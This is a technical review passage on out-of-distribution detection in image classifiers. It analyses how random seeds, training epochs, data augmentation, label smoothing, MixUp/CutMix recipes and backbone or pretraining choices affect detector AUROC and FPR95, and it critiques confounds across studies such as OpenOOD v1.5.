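Each row describes a single checkpoint, and Krumpl and colleagues didn't retrain any of them with other seeds, so a difference of 0.8 points could be chance. Some detectors may also have improved while others got worse, which the averages wouldn't show. These five networks are still better evidence about training length than the open-set results. They give no reason to expect double-digit gains from extra epochs on a network that has already trained for a reasonable time.

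### What ten random seeds did to the scores

A random seed fixes a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training images. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100, ten times each, changing only the seed. Accuracy, the usual measure, varied little across each network's ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for both networks.

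They then applied seven detectors to every network. Three use the logits: MSP, the maximum logit and energy. The other four use the features: KNN, Mahalanobis distance and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF compares how densely the training data surrounds an image with how densely it surrounds that image's neighbours. The table gives the mean AUROC and the standard deviation across seeds.

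| Detector | ResNet: CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | ResNet: CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | MobileNet: CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | MobileNet: CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 85.87 ± 0.42 | 78.11 ± 4.21 | 76.53 ± 0.35 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 87.74 ± 0.42 | 82.47 ± 4.60 | 77.73 ± 0.54 |
| Energy | 84.27 ± 1.52 | 87.77 ± 0.42 | 82.92 ± 4.75 | 77.63 ± 0.58 |
| KNN | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 64.27 ± 7.68 | 65.20 ± 7.63 | 62.04 ± 1.53 |
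| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 63.94 ± 6.84 | 70.52 ± 7.08 | 58.19 ± 2.25 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 82.96 ± 7.03 | 60.15 ± 3.82 | 76.23 ± 3.88 | 63.46 ± 1.39 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.80 ± 6.30 | 57.76 ± 3.38 | 82.72 ± 3.47 | 65.89 ± 2.01 |

KNN's best and worst seeds on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, were 50.02 AUROC points apart. Because AUROC can't exceed 100%, the worst run must have been no better than chance. Depending on the seed, KNN ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors. Szyc and colleagues also report its true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate (100% minus FPR95), which averaged 19.3% with a standard deviation of 19.2 points.

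Other comparisons were far steadier. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy came first on all ten ResNets, the maximum logit second and MSP third. Energy's average lead over the maximum logit was only 0.03 points, much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.42 for each. The order held because both ran on the same ten networks, and a seed that raised one detector's result raised the other's by almost the same amount. The standard deviation across seeds can therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty in comparing two closely related detectors on the same networks. It matters much more when the detectors run on different networks.

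Szyc and colleagues also checked whether the choice of test images could cause such swings. They drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images each and scored them all with the same trained network. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.27 points, and no detector's scores varied by more than 1.5 points. The choice of OOD images therefore has far too small an effect to explain the spread across seeds.

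### The final epoch, the data split and the meaning of "ResNet"

Within a single training run, detection results can also depend on the epoch at which training stops. Szyc and colleagues saved and tested each network after every epoch, and stopped training once the training loss had not improved for ten epochs. In the later part of training, accuracy barely changed. When the other CIFAR dataset supplied the OOD images, AUROC was fairly steady and the detectors kept their order. With SVHN, AUROC fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch and some detectors changed places, so stopping a few epochs earlier could have changed which detector ranked first.

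The network's name leaves room for variation too. CIFAR images are much smaller than ImageNet's, so programmers adapt ResNet by changing its filter sizes, its pooling or its number of layers. Szyc and colleagues trained three public implementations, all of them versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110. With SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC scores were:

| Implementation | Accuracy (%) | MSP | Maximum logit | KNN | Mahalanobis |
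|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.50 | 89.44 | 88.99 | 92.54 | 91.29 |
| Second | 93.64 | 85.32 | 80.05 | 93.61 | 90.07 |
| Third | 92.91 | 76.60 | 70.13 | 88.94 | 89.69 |

The maximum logit's score fell by 18.9 points from the first implementation to the third, while KNN's varied by only 4.7. In the seed experiment, KNN was the less stable method. If seeds affect these networks as they affected the ten ResNets, the maximum logit's drop is too large to be a seed effect, but KNN's variation could easily be one. Szyc and colleagues describe the three accuracies as similar, but they span 1.6 points and fall in the same order as the logit scores, so some of the decline may reflect weaker classifiers.

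Another experiment pooled the training and test images and randomly re-split them ten times. Accuracy varied by half a point or less. The maximum logit was again less stable than KNN. On MobileNet with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its standard deviation was 6.81 points, compared with 0.54 in the seed experiment, while KNN's stayed at about 1.5.

Chance differences between data splits may not explain all of this. In the supplementary results from Szyc and colleagues, the maximum logit's true negative rate on those MobileNets had a standard deviation of 23.1 points and a range of 53.7. Ten evenly spaced values over that range would have a standard deviation of 17 or 18, so the real results must have clustered towards the two ends. There seem to have been two kinds of run, which would suggest that some other factor also varied.

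The ResNets raise a similar doubt. Their average accuracy was 92.73% in the seed experiment and 94.41% in the split experiment, a difference of about six standard deviations. Redrawing the split at random shouldn't raise average accuracy by that much, so the training probably differed in some other respect. KNN's standard deviation on SVHN was 14.89 points across seeds and 3.13 across splits, but this is weak evidence about whether the seed or the split matters more.

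### The same test on text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, but Szyc and colleagues ran one experiment on news articles. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify articles as world affairs, sport or business, and used science and technology articles as the OOD set. Accuracy averaged 97.49% across eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

Detection again varied far more than classification. MSP averaged 71.06%, with a standard deviation of 11.79 points and a range of 35.68. The standard deviation was 7.54 for the maximum logit, 5.21 for KNN and 2.57 for Mahalanobis distance, which was the steadiest. Szyc and colleagues say that the conclusions match those from the image experiment. The overall instability does match, but on text the logit scores varied more than most of the feature scores.

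### Why distances between features can be unstable

On the ten CIFAR-10 ResNets, every feature-based detector varied more than every logit-based one. This may be because the classifier's last layer reduces about 2,000 features to ten logits, so the features can change in about 1,990 independent directions without affecting any logit. If W holds the classifier's weights and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the features h and h + v give identical predictions.

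Cross-entropy depends only on the logits, so it doesn't directly control the features along those spare directions. Two seeds can produce equally accurate networks that place images of house numbers at very different distances from the training images. KNN and Mahalanobis scores reflect that difference, while the logits may hardly change.

Szyc and colleagues emphasise a shortage of data. Feature-based detectors rely on an estimate of how each known class is distributed, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to describe a space of about 2,000 dimensions, so any such estimate is fragile. But all ten seeds used the same training images, so a shortage of images can't create differences between the runs, although it could amplify them. This explanation also fits KNN less well than Mahalanobis distance, because KNN doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, yet KNN varied most between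 runs.

Neither explanation predicts the BERT result. A likely reason is that every BERT run started from the same pretrained network, which would keep the features similar across seeds, while the new classification layer started from different weights in each run. If so, stability across seeds depends on which parts of the network are newly initialized, and logit scores are not always safer.

### Why OpenOOD v1.5 found much smaller deviations

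In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several seeds, and most of the leading detectors varied by less than a point. The difference from the earlier study is greatest for KNN.

| | Szyc and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet, mostly 152 layers | ResNet, 18 layers |
| End of training | After ten epochs without a lower training loss | After 100 epochs, cosine schedule |
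| Number of runs | 10 | 3 |
| OOD data | SVHN | Average of MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 92.73 ± 0.27 | 95.06 ± 0.30 |
| KNN, standard deviation of AUROC | 14.89 | 0.14 |
| Mahalanobis, standard deviation | 6.29 | 1.36 |
| Maximum logit, standard deviation | 1.51 | 0.89 |

Accuracy varied by the same amount in both studies, so it gives no warning of unstable detection.

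Averaging over test sets explains only a small part of the gap. If KNN had a standard deviation of 14.89 points on SVHN and zero on the other three far-OOD sets, the average of the four would still have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, more than 25 times the reported 0.14. Only an improbable cancellation between test sets could explain the rest.

Three runs can also miss an occasional bad seed, but that is unlikely to have happened here. KNN's far-OOD deviation was 0.17 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.22 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Across three datasets, none of the nine networks showed any sign of the collapse that Szyc and colleagues saw.

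Training is a more likely explanation. The 18-layer networks were 2.3 points more accurate than the much deeper ResNets of Szyc and colleagues, which suggests that the deeper networks were trained with a weaker recipe. KNN also did much worse on those ResNets, averaging 64.3% at detecting CIFAR-100, while Zhang and colleagues report 90.6% for KNN on a near-OOD group of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

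The stopping rules may also contribute. A cosine schedule brings the learning rate close to zero by the last epoch, so the weights barely change at the end of training. With early stopping, each seed can stop at a different epoch, so differences between seeds also include fluctuation between epochs. Differences in how the two groups implemented KNN could also matter. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

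A 50-point swing seems possible but not typical. Even under the OpenOOD protocol, some detectors varied a lot. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD standard deviation was 2.4 points for Mahalanobis distance and 4.8 for GRAM. Zhang and colleagues used a single pretrained checkpoint for post-hoc methods on the full ImageNet, so those results have no standard deviations across seeds. A one-point lead on ImageNet might not hold after retraining, even though their smaller networks were stable.

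### Choosing a checkpoint with OOD data

When scores vary by seed and epoch, a researcher who reports the best checkpoint gets a higher score without improving the method. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten independent runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The maximum logit has a standard deviation of 1.51 points on SVHN, so the best of ten runs would average 2.3 points above the mean, as much as many published gains. For Mahalanobis distance, with a standard deviation of 6.29 points, the difference would be 9.7 points.

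If two methods were equally good and each had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, picking the best of ten runs for one and a single run for the other would create an apparent lead of about 2.3 points. Picking the best of ten checkpoints from neighbouring epochs usually inflates the score less than picking the best of ten seeds, because those checkpoints resemble each other. Choosing runs or checkpoints by ID accuracy largely avoids the problem, provided that random variation in accuracy isn't closely tied to variation in detection.

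Selecting on the test images inflates the result, because part of the winning score is luck on those images. Selecting on separate OOD images is more defensible. Zhang and colleagues choose checkpoints using validation images from both inside and outside the known classes. For the CIFAR benchmarks, their OOD validation set contains 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test set.

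This keeps the test images out of the selection, but the validation images still come from TinyImageNet, which also supplies one of the two near-OOD test sets. A checkpoint that does well on one part of TinyImageNet will probably do well on the rest, whereas a team deploying a detector may have no images beforehand that resemble the ones it will meet. The comparison is also fair only if every method, including the baseline, gets the same choice of checkpoints.

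Zhang and colleagues name OpenGAN among earlier methods whose developers used test samples to set hyperparameters. OpenGAN trains a discriminator network to tell known images from unknown ones. For CIFAR-10 under the OpenOOD protocol, it averaged 53.7% on near-OOD data and 54.6% on far-OOD data, barely above chance, with standard deviations of 7.7 and 15.5 points. It may have done poorly because its hyperparameters could no longer be set on test samples, though the change of network and training set-up could also have hurt it.

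## Data augmentation and label smoothing

In the few comparisons that isolate training length, average detection scores change by only a point or two. Other training choices can have larger effects. Distorting the training images has raised or lowered AUROC by up to four points. Training on blended images and labels can make a network classify far more OOD images as in-distribution, even though it improves accuracy on ordinary images.

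### What the techniques do to images and labels

| Technique | Training image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Receives a set number of randomly chosen distortions | Unchanged |
| AugMix | Becomes a blend of the original and several distorted copies | Unchanged |
| PixMix | Becomes a blend of the original and patterned pictures such as fractals | Unchanged |
| MixUp | Becomes a weighted average of two training images | The same weighted average of both labels |
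| CutMix | Has a rectangle from a second image pasted over it | An average weighted by area |
| Label smoothing | Unchanged | Gives a little probability to every class |

RandAugment has two settings, the number of distortions and their strength. *SmoothOperator* used two distortions per image, with strength 30 for birds and 15 for cars and aircraft. AugMix changes the loss as well as the data, adding a term that penalizes different predictions for differently distorted copies of the same image.

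MixUp combines images xᵢ and xⱼ, and their labels yᵢ and yⱼ, with the same random weight λ:

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ŷ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7 and the images show a dog and a cat, the network should answer 70% dog and 30% cat.

Label smoothing replaces a label y with

y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/C

where C is the number of classes and ε is the smoothing strength. With three classes and ε = 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

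This changes how training affects feature length. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of r, 0 and 0, lengthening a correctly classified image's feature vector from r = 2 to r = 5 cut the loss from 0.24 to 0.01. With the smoothed label, the same increase raises the loss from 0.64 to 1.01. The loss is lowest at r = log 8, or about 2.08, where the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 80%.

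The loss on a smoothed label is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(1 + C(1 − ε)/ε). With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. MixUp also limits the gap on blended images. In the dog and cat example, the ideal gap between the two logits is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

### How augmentation changes detection scores

Zhang and colleagues tested six augmentation methods on ImageNet and on its 200-class subset. Three are not in the table above. StyleAugment repaints images in the style of artworks, DeepAugment distorts images with randomly altered image-processing networks, and RegMixup adds a MixUp loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images.

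Each cell in the table below gives the near-OOD figure and then the far-OOD figure. The first row shows AUROC for a plain network, and the other rows show the change in points.

| Training | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, ReAct | ImageNet, ASH | ImageNet-200, MSP | ImageNet-200, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (AUROC, %) | 76.02, 85.23 | 77.38, 93.67 | 78.17, 95.74 | 83.34, 90.13 | 82.38, 93.90 |
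| StyleAugment | −0.24, +0.50 | −0.68, −1.79 | +0.04, −0.84 | −2.35, −1.69 | −1.73, −0.20 |
| RandAugment | +0.58, +0.04 | +0.92, −0.17 | +1.64, −0.73 | −0.17, +0.21 | −0.82, +0.63 |
| AugMix | +1.47, +1.44 | +2.56, +0.03 | +3.99, +0.31 | +0.15, +0.55 | +0.49, +0.76 |
| DeepAugment | +0.65, +1.03 | +1.05, −1.55 | +0.97, −1.84 | −1.95, −1.34 | −1.77, −0.06 |
| PixMix | +0.84, +0.40 | +1.74, −2.08 | +0.75, −3.57 | −1.19, +0.10 | −1.02, +1.11 |
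| RegMixup | +1.02, +1.08 | +0.30, −1.22 | +0.28, −0.39 | +0.79, +0.68 | −3.00, −1.16 |

AugMix improves every score in the table. With ASH, it raises near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best result in the benchmark at the time.

The other methods have mixed effects. On ImageNet, augmentation improves near-OOD detection in 16 of 18 cases but far-OOD detection in only eight, six of which use MSP. Far-OOD scores usually fall with ReAct and ASH, which edit activations. For example, PixMix lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 95.74% to 92.17%. On ImageNet-200, PixMix raises ASH's far-OOD AUROC by 1.11 points, but augmentation improves near-OOD detection in only three of 12 cases.

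Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation and post-hoc detectors complement each other. AugMix supports this on ImageNet, where it widens ASH's near-OOD lead over MSP from 2.2 to 4.7 points. RegMixup has the opposite effect on ImageNet-200. It improves MSP by 0.79 points and lowers ASH from 82.38% to 79.38%, so MSP's lead over ASH grows from 1.0 to 4.8 points. Augmentation can also change which method ranks first. On near-OOD data, ASH leads ReAct on the plain ImageNet network, but ReAct leads by 0.2 points on the network trained with PixMix.

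In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also found that which method did better depended on how a ResNet-50 was trained. GradNorm, which scores images by the size of the network's gradients, beat VIM on a network trained with added noise but lost to it on one trained with AutoAugment, an augmentation method similar to RandAugment.

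Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by discouraging the model from relying on spurious features, such as fine textures that happen to accompany a class in the training photographs. An OOD image that shares such a texture would then trigger a weaker response. This is plausible for near-OOD images, but it doesn't explain why far-OOD scores so often fall with ReAct and ASH, since a weaker response to irrelevant texture should help there too.

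Augmentation has larger effects in full-spectrum detection, a harder test in which detectors should accept blurred or restyled images of known classes as familiar. On ImageNet, AugMix improved near-OOD AUROC by 2.35 points with MSP and by 8.45 with SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class. AugMix trains the network on distorted images, so the network's features probably change less when a familiar image is blurred. The gains don't extend to every detector. PixMix lowered GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC from 83.49% to 70.00%.

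### The augmented networks may have trained for longer

Differences in training also confound the ImageNet comparison. Its plain network is the original ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library of vision models whose standard recipe runs for 90 epochs. For methods that alter training, Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints published by each method's developers where possible, and otherwise fine-tuned the torchvision network for another 30 epochs.

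The AugMix network appears to have trained for twice as long as the plain one. Its accuracy in this benchmark is 77.63%, identical to that of an AugMix checkpoint that Krumpl and colleagues list at 180 epochs, so the two are almost certainly the same network. The gain of 3.99 points with ASH therefore combines the effects of augmentation and 90 extra epochs. The comparison doesn't include a plain network trained for 180 epochs, which would separate the two effects.

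The PixMix network's training length may be closer to the baseline's. Its accuracy of 77.44% nearly matches the 77.43% of the checkpoint that Krumpl and colleagues list at 90 epochs, although that count may leave out training inherited from an earlier network. The RandAugment network's accuracy of 76.90% doesn't match the 77.65% of their 270-epoch version, so it may be one of the fine-tuned networks, which have also had more training than the plain one.

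The ImageNet-200 results offer a partial check on whether longer training explains the ImageNet gains, because Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet-200 networks themselves, by default for 100 epochs. AugMix improved near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by only 0.15 points with MSP and 0.49 with ASH, roughly a tenth of its gains on ImageNet. One would expect these smaller gains if much of the ImageNet improvement came from longer training.

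Other explanations are possible, however. The ImageNet-200 networks were smaller, with 18 layers instead of 50, and had fewer classes to learn. Augmentation also makes the training images harder, so 100 epochs may have been too few for it to help. PixMix and DeepAugment made the classifier more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on ImageNet-200, which supports this possibility. Comparing networks with and without augmentation after the same number of epochs is therefore not always fair, and it would be better to train both for several lengths of time.

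Extra epochs may not have helped AugMix at all. In the earlier comparison of PixMix checkpoints, doubling the training length lowered average AUROC by 0.8 points. Augmentation could account for almost all of AugMix's ImageNet gain, but these experiments can't show how much.

### Why label smoothing can hurt detection

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, isolated label smoothing more directly. They trained the same WideResNet with different smoothing strengths for 150 epochs on each of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD images included digits, clothing, scenes and TinyImageNet photographs. Smoothing usually improved classification accuracy, but it made detection worse at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing made it worse still.

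They explain the damage by comparing smoothing with Outlier Exposure. Write H for cross-entropy, q for the correct label and U for equal probability on every class. For predictions p_in on familiar images and p_out on outliers, the two losses are

Outlier Exposure: H(q, p_in) + λH(U, p_out)

Label smoothing: (1 − ε)H(q, p_in) + εH(U, p_in)

Outlier Exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly across classes on outliers. Label smoothing pushes predictions on in-distribution images toward the same uniform distribution, so it partly trains the network to treat those images as outliers.

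The formulas support the comparison, but they don't show that detection must get worse. A smoothed label still favours the correct class, and if smoothing lowered confidence on familiar and OOD images in the same proportion, AUROC would stay the same. The drop in detection must therefore come from smoothing lowering confidence proportionally more on familiar images than on OOD images.

A second experiment suggests that the harm comes from spreading probability uniformly, and that other soft labels can be harmless. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. Lee and Cheon fine-tuned a teacher with Outlier Exposure and then trained a student on familiar images only. The student still detected outliers well. Its AUROC was 90.95% with MNIST as the OOD data and 94.50% with SVHN, compared with 84.28% and 94.19%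 for the teacher.

A teacher model might give a picture of a cat some probability of being a dog and almost none of being a lorry. Label smoothing gives dog and lorry equal probability, which discards information about how the classes resemble each other.

Zhu and colleagues also found that, among the ResNet-50 networks they compared, MSP and KNN performed best on a distilled one. The distilled network's higher accuracy may explain part of this result, because their error rate counts misclassified familiar images as ones the detector should reject.

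### How blended labels change the features

Krumpl and colleagues compared the four ResNet-50 networks from the earlier discussion of feature length. One was trained with a standard recipe, one with MixUp and one with CutMix. The fourth used the TorchVision 2 recipe, which combined MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the weights. As accuracy rose from one recipe to the next, detection got worse.

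| | Standard | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.19 | 77.55 | 78.62 | 80.92 |
| Maximum logit, FPR95 on iNaturalist (%) | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| ReAct, FPR95 on iNaturalist (%) | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |
| Average FPR95, 21 detectors and eight OOD sets (%) | 42.05 | 52.89 | 58.89 | 62.90 |

The feature vectors became shorter and varied less from image to image, and TorchVision 2 had the strongest effect. MixUp also lowered the participation ratio, which measures how many directions in feature space carry a meaningful share of the variation. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2.

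TorchVision 2 also made the features much sparser. The share of activations below 0.001 rose more than a hundredfold, so it must have been under 1% in the standard network.

The maximum logits fell into a narrower range, and those for familiar and OOD images overlapped more. Only the overlap hurts detection, since halving every logit would narrow the range without changing the order of the images. The overlap may arise because, with blended and smoothed labels, lengthening the feature vectors no longer lowers the loss once the network reaches the confidence set by the labels. Ordinary training gives easy familiar images higher maximum logits than OOD images, and much of that gap would then disappear.

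Another result fits this account. For most networks, detectors score about ten AUROC points higher at separating familiar images from OOD images when the network classified the familiar images correctly than when it misclassified them. Krumpl and colleagues found almost no such gap on the MixUp and CutMix networks.

### Why activation clipping fails

ReAct's cap relies on a pattern found in standard networks. Familiar images tend to activate many units at similar levels, whereas OOD images produce lower but more variable activations. The cap therefore removes more of the response to OOD images. The invented example below has four units and uses the sum of their activations in place of the logit.

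| | Familiar image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 (sum 4.0) | 0.2, 3.6, 0.2, 0.2 (sum 4.2) |
| Sum after a cap of 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Sparse features | 0, 2.0, 0, 0 (sum 2.0) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 (sum 1.5) |
| Sum after a cap of 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The cap corrects the order of the two images when the features are standard. With sparse features, the order is already right, and the cap reverses it because the familiar image depends on one strong activation.

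The example shows how clipping can become harmful, but the real activations may not follow this exact pattern. Judging by FPR95, ReAct seems to do worse than the maximum logit only with the heaviest recipe, TorchVision 2. ReAct beat the maximum logit by 13.9 points on the standard network, 17.2 with MixUp and 12.4 with CutMix, but was 11.0 points worse with TorchVision 2. MixUp and CutMix therefore hurt both detectors by similar amounts, and ReAct degraded much more than the maximum logit only when the recipe combined them with label smoothing and the other changes.

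A poorly chosen cap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their main experiments, Krumpl and colleagues tuned ReAct's cap for each network, choosing between the 70th and 99th percentiles of activations.

Detectors that use distances or correlations between features, such as KNN and GRAM, degraded less. Uniformly shortening the feature vectors does not affect KNN, which compares only their directions.

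The four-network comparison doesn't show which ingredients of the training recipes raised FPR95, because TorchVision 2 changes several at once. The checkpoints may also differ in training length, which Krumpl and colleagues don't list for these four, and each recipe has only one checkpoint. But extra epochs alone are unlikely to raise FPR95 by 27 to 47 points, since doubling PixMix's training raised its average by less than two.

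Keeping some ordinary labels seems to limit the harm. RegMixup, which trains on both blended and unblended images, had an average FPR95 of 45.9%, compared with 52.9% for MixUp.

### Results in which smoothing helps

Vaze and colleagues found that label smoothing raised their baseline's AUROC on TinyImageNet by 4.6 points. More recently, *SmoothOperator* reported gains on images of birds, aircraft and cars. Its experiments include supervised contrastive networks trained with no smoothing, with smoothing of a fixed strength, and with smoothing whose strength varies between images.

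The varying strength depends on how clearly the network recognises each training image. Let uᵢ be the highest probability given to any wrong class, minus the probability given to the correct one. Image i then receives a smoothing strength of

εᵢ = 2ε / (1 + exp(|α|uᵢ))

where ε is the usual fixed strength and α controls how much it varies. For the aircraft networks, ε was 0.2 and |α| was 4. An image with 95% on the correct class and 5% on the nearest rival gets a strength of 0.39. If a wrong class leads by 50 percentage points, the strength is only 0.05. Difficult images therefore keep a strong pull towards their own class, while smoothing relaxes the pull on easy ones.

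The table shows average AUROC over three seeds, using MSP as the detector.

| Unseen classes | No smoothing (%) | Fixed smoothing (%) | Varying smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 74.85 | 76.65 | 78.18 |
| Birds, hard | 66.51 | 68.76 | 69.34 |
| Aircraft, easy | 77.14 | 80.28 | 80.38 |
| Aircraft, hard | 75.53 | 74.82 | 76.63 |
| Cars, easy | 86.37 | 88.49 | 88.14 |
| Cars, hard | 78.75 | 78.70 | 78.69 |

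Fixed smoothing improved four of the six results by 1.8 to 3.1 points, and the average by 1.4. Varying the strength added another 0.6 points on average but made almost no difference on three of the tests. The standard deviation across seeds was often around one point, so the evidence is stronger for smoothing itself than for varying its strength.

### What could explain the conflict

The results partly agree. Two of Lee and Cheon's three training sets were SVHN and CIFAR-10, and Vaze and colleagues also got their best results on those datasets without label smoothing. The conflict is mainly between those results and the gains from smoothing on TinyImageNet, birds, aircraft and cars.

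The most likely explanation for the last three is where smoothing enters the training. *SmoothOperator* applies it while the network learns its features, using a contrastive loss on vectors rescaled to length one, and then trains a new final layer to classify those features with ordinary labels. Smoothing therefore shapes the features without directly limiting the gap between logits. Lee and Cheon instead trained the whole network, including the layer that produces the logits, on smoothed labels.

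This doesn't explain the gain on TinyImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues used smoothed labels in ordinary cross-entropy training. Smoothing also made their small network more accurate on this difficult task, so better features may have outweighed the loss of confidence. A shortage of training images can't be the full explanation, because TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 both have 500 per class, but smoothing hurt detection on CIFAR-100.

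The type of OOD image may matter too. Vaze and colleagues and *SmoothOperator* tested unseen classes from the same dataset, while Lee and Cheon mostly used images from quite different datasets. Smoothing could help with the first kind and hurt with the second. But the *SmoothOperator* results give this idea little support, since fixed smoothing improved the easy tests by an average of 2.4 points and the hard ones by only 0.5.

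Retraining only the final layer of Lee and Cheon's smoothed networks, using ordinary labels, would help to show how label smoothing harms detection. If detection recovered, the damage would be mainly in the logits; otherwise, smoothing would have damaged the features as well.

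## Larger backbones and pretraining data

Replacing a ResNet-50 with a larger, newer network can simultaneously change the number of parameters, the architecture, and the pretraining data (the images a network learns from before it trains on the target task). In the few comparisons that come close to changing only one of these, extra pretraining data improves detection most consistently. Some of that improvement may be an artefact, because the extra data often include classes that the test treats as unseen.

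### Which comparisons vary what

ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. Swin is a transformer that restricts this exchange to small windows, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. A letter after the name gives the size: T (tiny), S (small), B (base) or L (large).

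ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class dataset, with 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-21K is the full collection, with about 21,000 classes and 14 million images.

Most of the evidence beyond OpenOOD v1.5 comes from three studies. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) compared several architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detectors on 42 public checkpoints. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared a small convolutional network trained from scratch with a pretrained ViT.

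| Comparison | Size | Architecture | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: ResNet-50, ViT-B, Swin-T | Varies | Varies | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues: supervised ViT-B, CLIP, DINOv2 | Same | Same | Varies |
| Fort and colleagues: ResNets, ViTs, MLP-Mixer | Varies | Varies | Same |
| De la Jara and colleagues: sizes within a family | Varies | Same | Same |
| De la Jara and colleagues: with and without ImageNet-21K | Same | Same | Varies |
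| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier: VGG-13, ViT | Varies | Varies | Varies |

None of these comparisons fully controls the training recipe. De la Jara and colleagues warn that their checkpoints differ in optimisation as well as in size and pretraining, so differences between model families don't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Transformers without extra data

Zhang and colleagues tested three torchvision networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers ViT-B and Swin-T reached 81.1% and 81.6% accuracy, about five points above ResNet-50's 76.2%. Because accuracy and OOD detection often improve together, Zhang and colleagues expected the transformers to detect OOD images better too, but found no clear advantage.

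The ranking of detectors changed, however. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on both transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks.

The training recipe is another possible cause of the decline of ASH and ReAct on transformers. Torchvision's recipes for ViT-B and Swin-T run for 300 epochs and include MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing, while its 90-epoch ResNet-50 recipe uses none of these. ReAct can also fail without a transformer, as it did on the TorchVision 2 network that Krumpl and colleagues tested, a ResNet-50 trained with a similar mixture. Running ASH and ReAct on a ResNet-50 trained with the transformers' recipe would show how much of their decline comes from the architecture.

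### The jump on CIFAR-100

Transformers first gained their reputation for OOD detection from results with much more pretraining data. In 2021, the best published AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier was about 85%, from OpenHybrid. Fort and colleagues reached 96% by fine-tuning a ViT on CIFAR-100 after ImageNet-21K pretraining and applying the Mahalanobis distance. They also sorted images from the two datasets by eye and estimated human performance at 96%.

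The table covers all five of their ImageNet-21K networks. BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer passes information between patches through fully connected layers rather than a transformer's attention mechanism.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | MSP AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
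| ViT-B | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ViT-B with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |

A new detector can't explain the jump, because MSP, the 2016 baseline, scored 91.9% AUROC on ViT-B, nearly seven points above the best published method. Switching backbones changed AUROC by up to 14.5 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 10.9 for MSP, whereas switching between these two detectors on a single backbone changed it by at most 6.4 points.

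Pretraining data isn't enough on its own either. The smaller BiT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but it scored below OpenHybrid. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B, but its AUROC was 5.4 points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and 8.2 points lower with MSP. MLP-Mixer nearly matched ViT-B, so attention doesn't seem to be essential.

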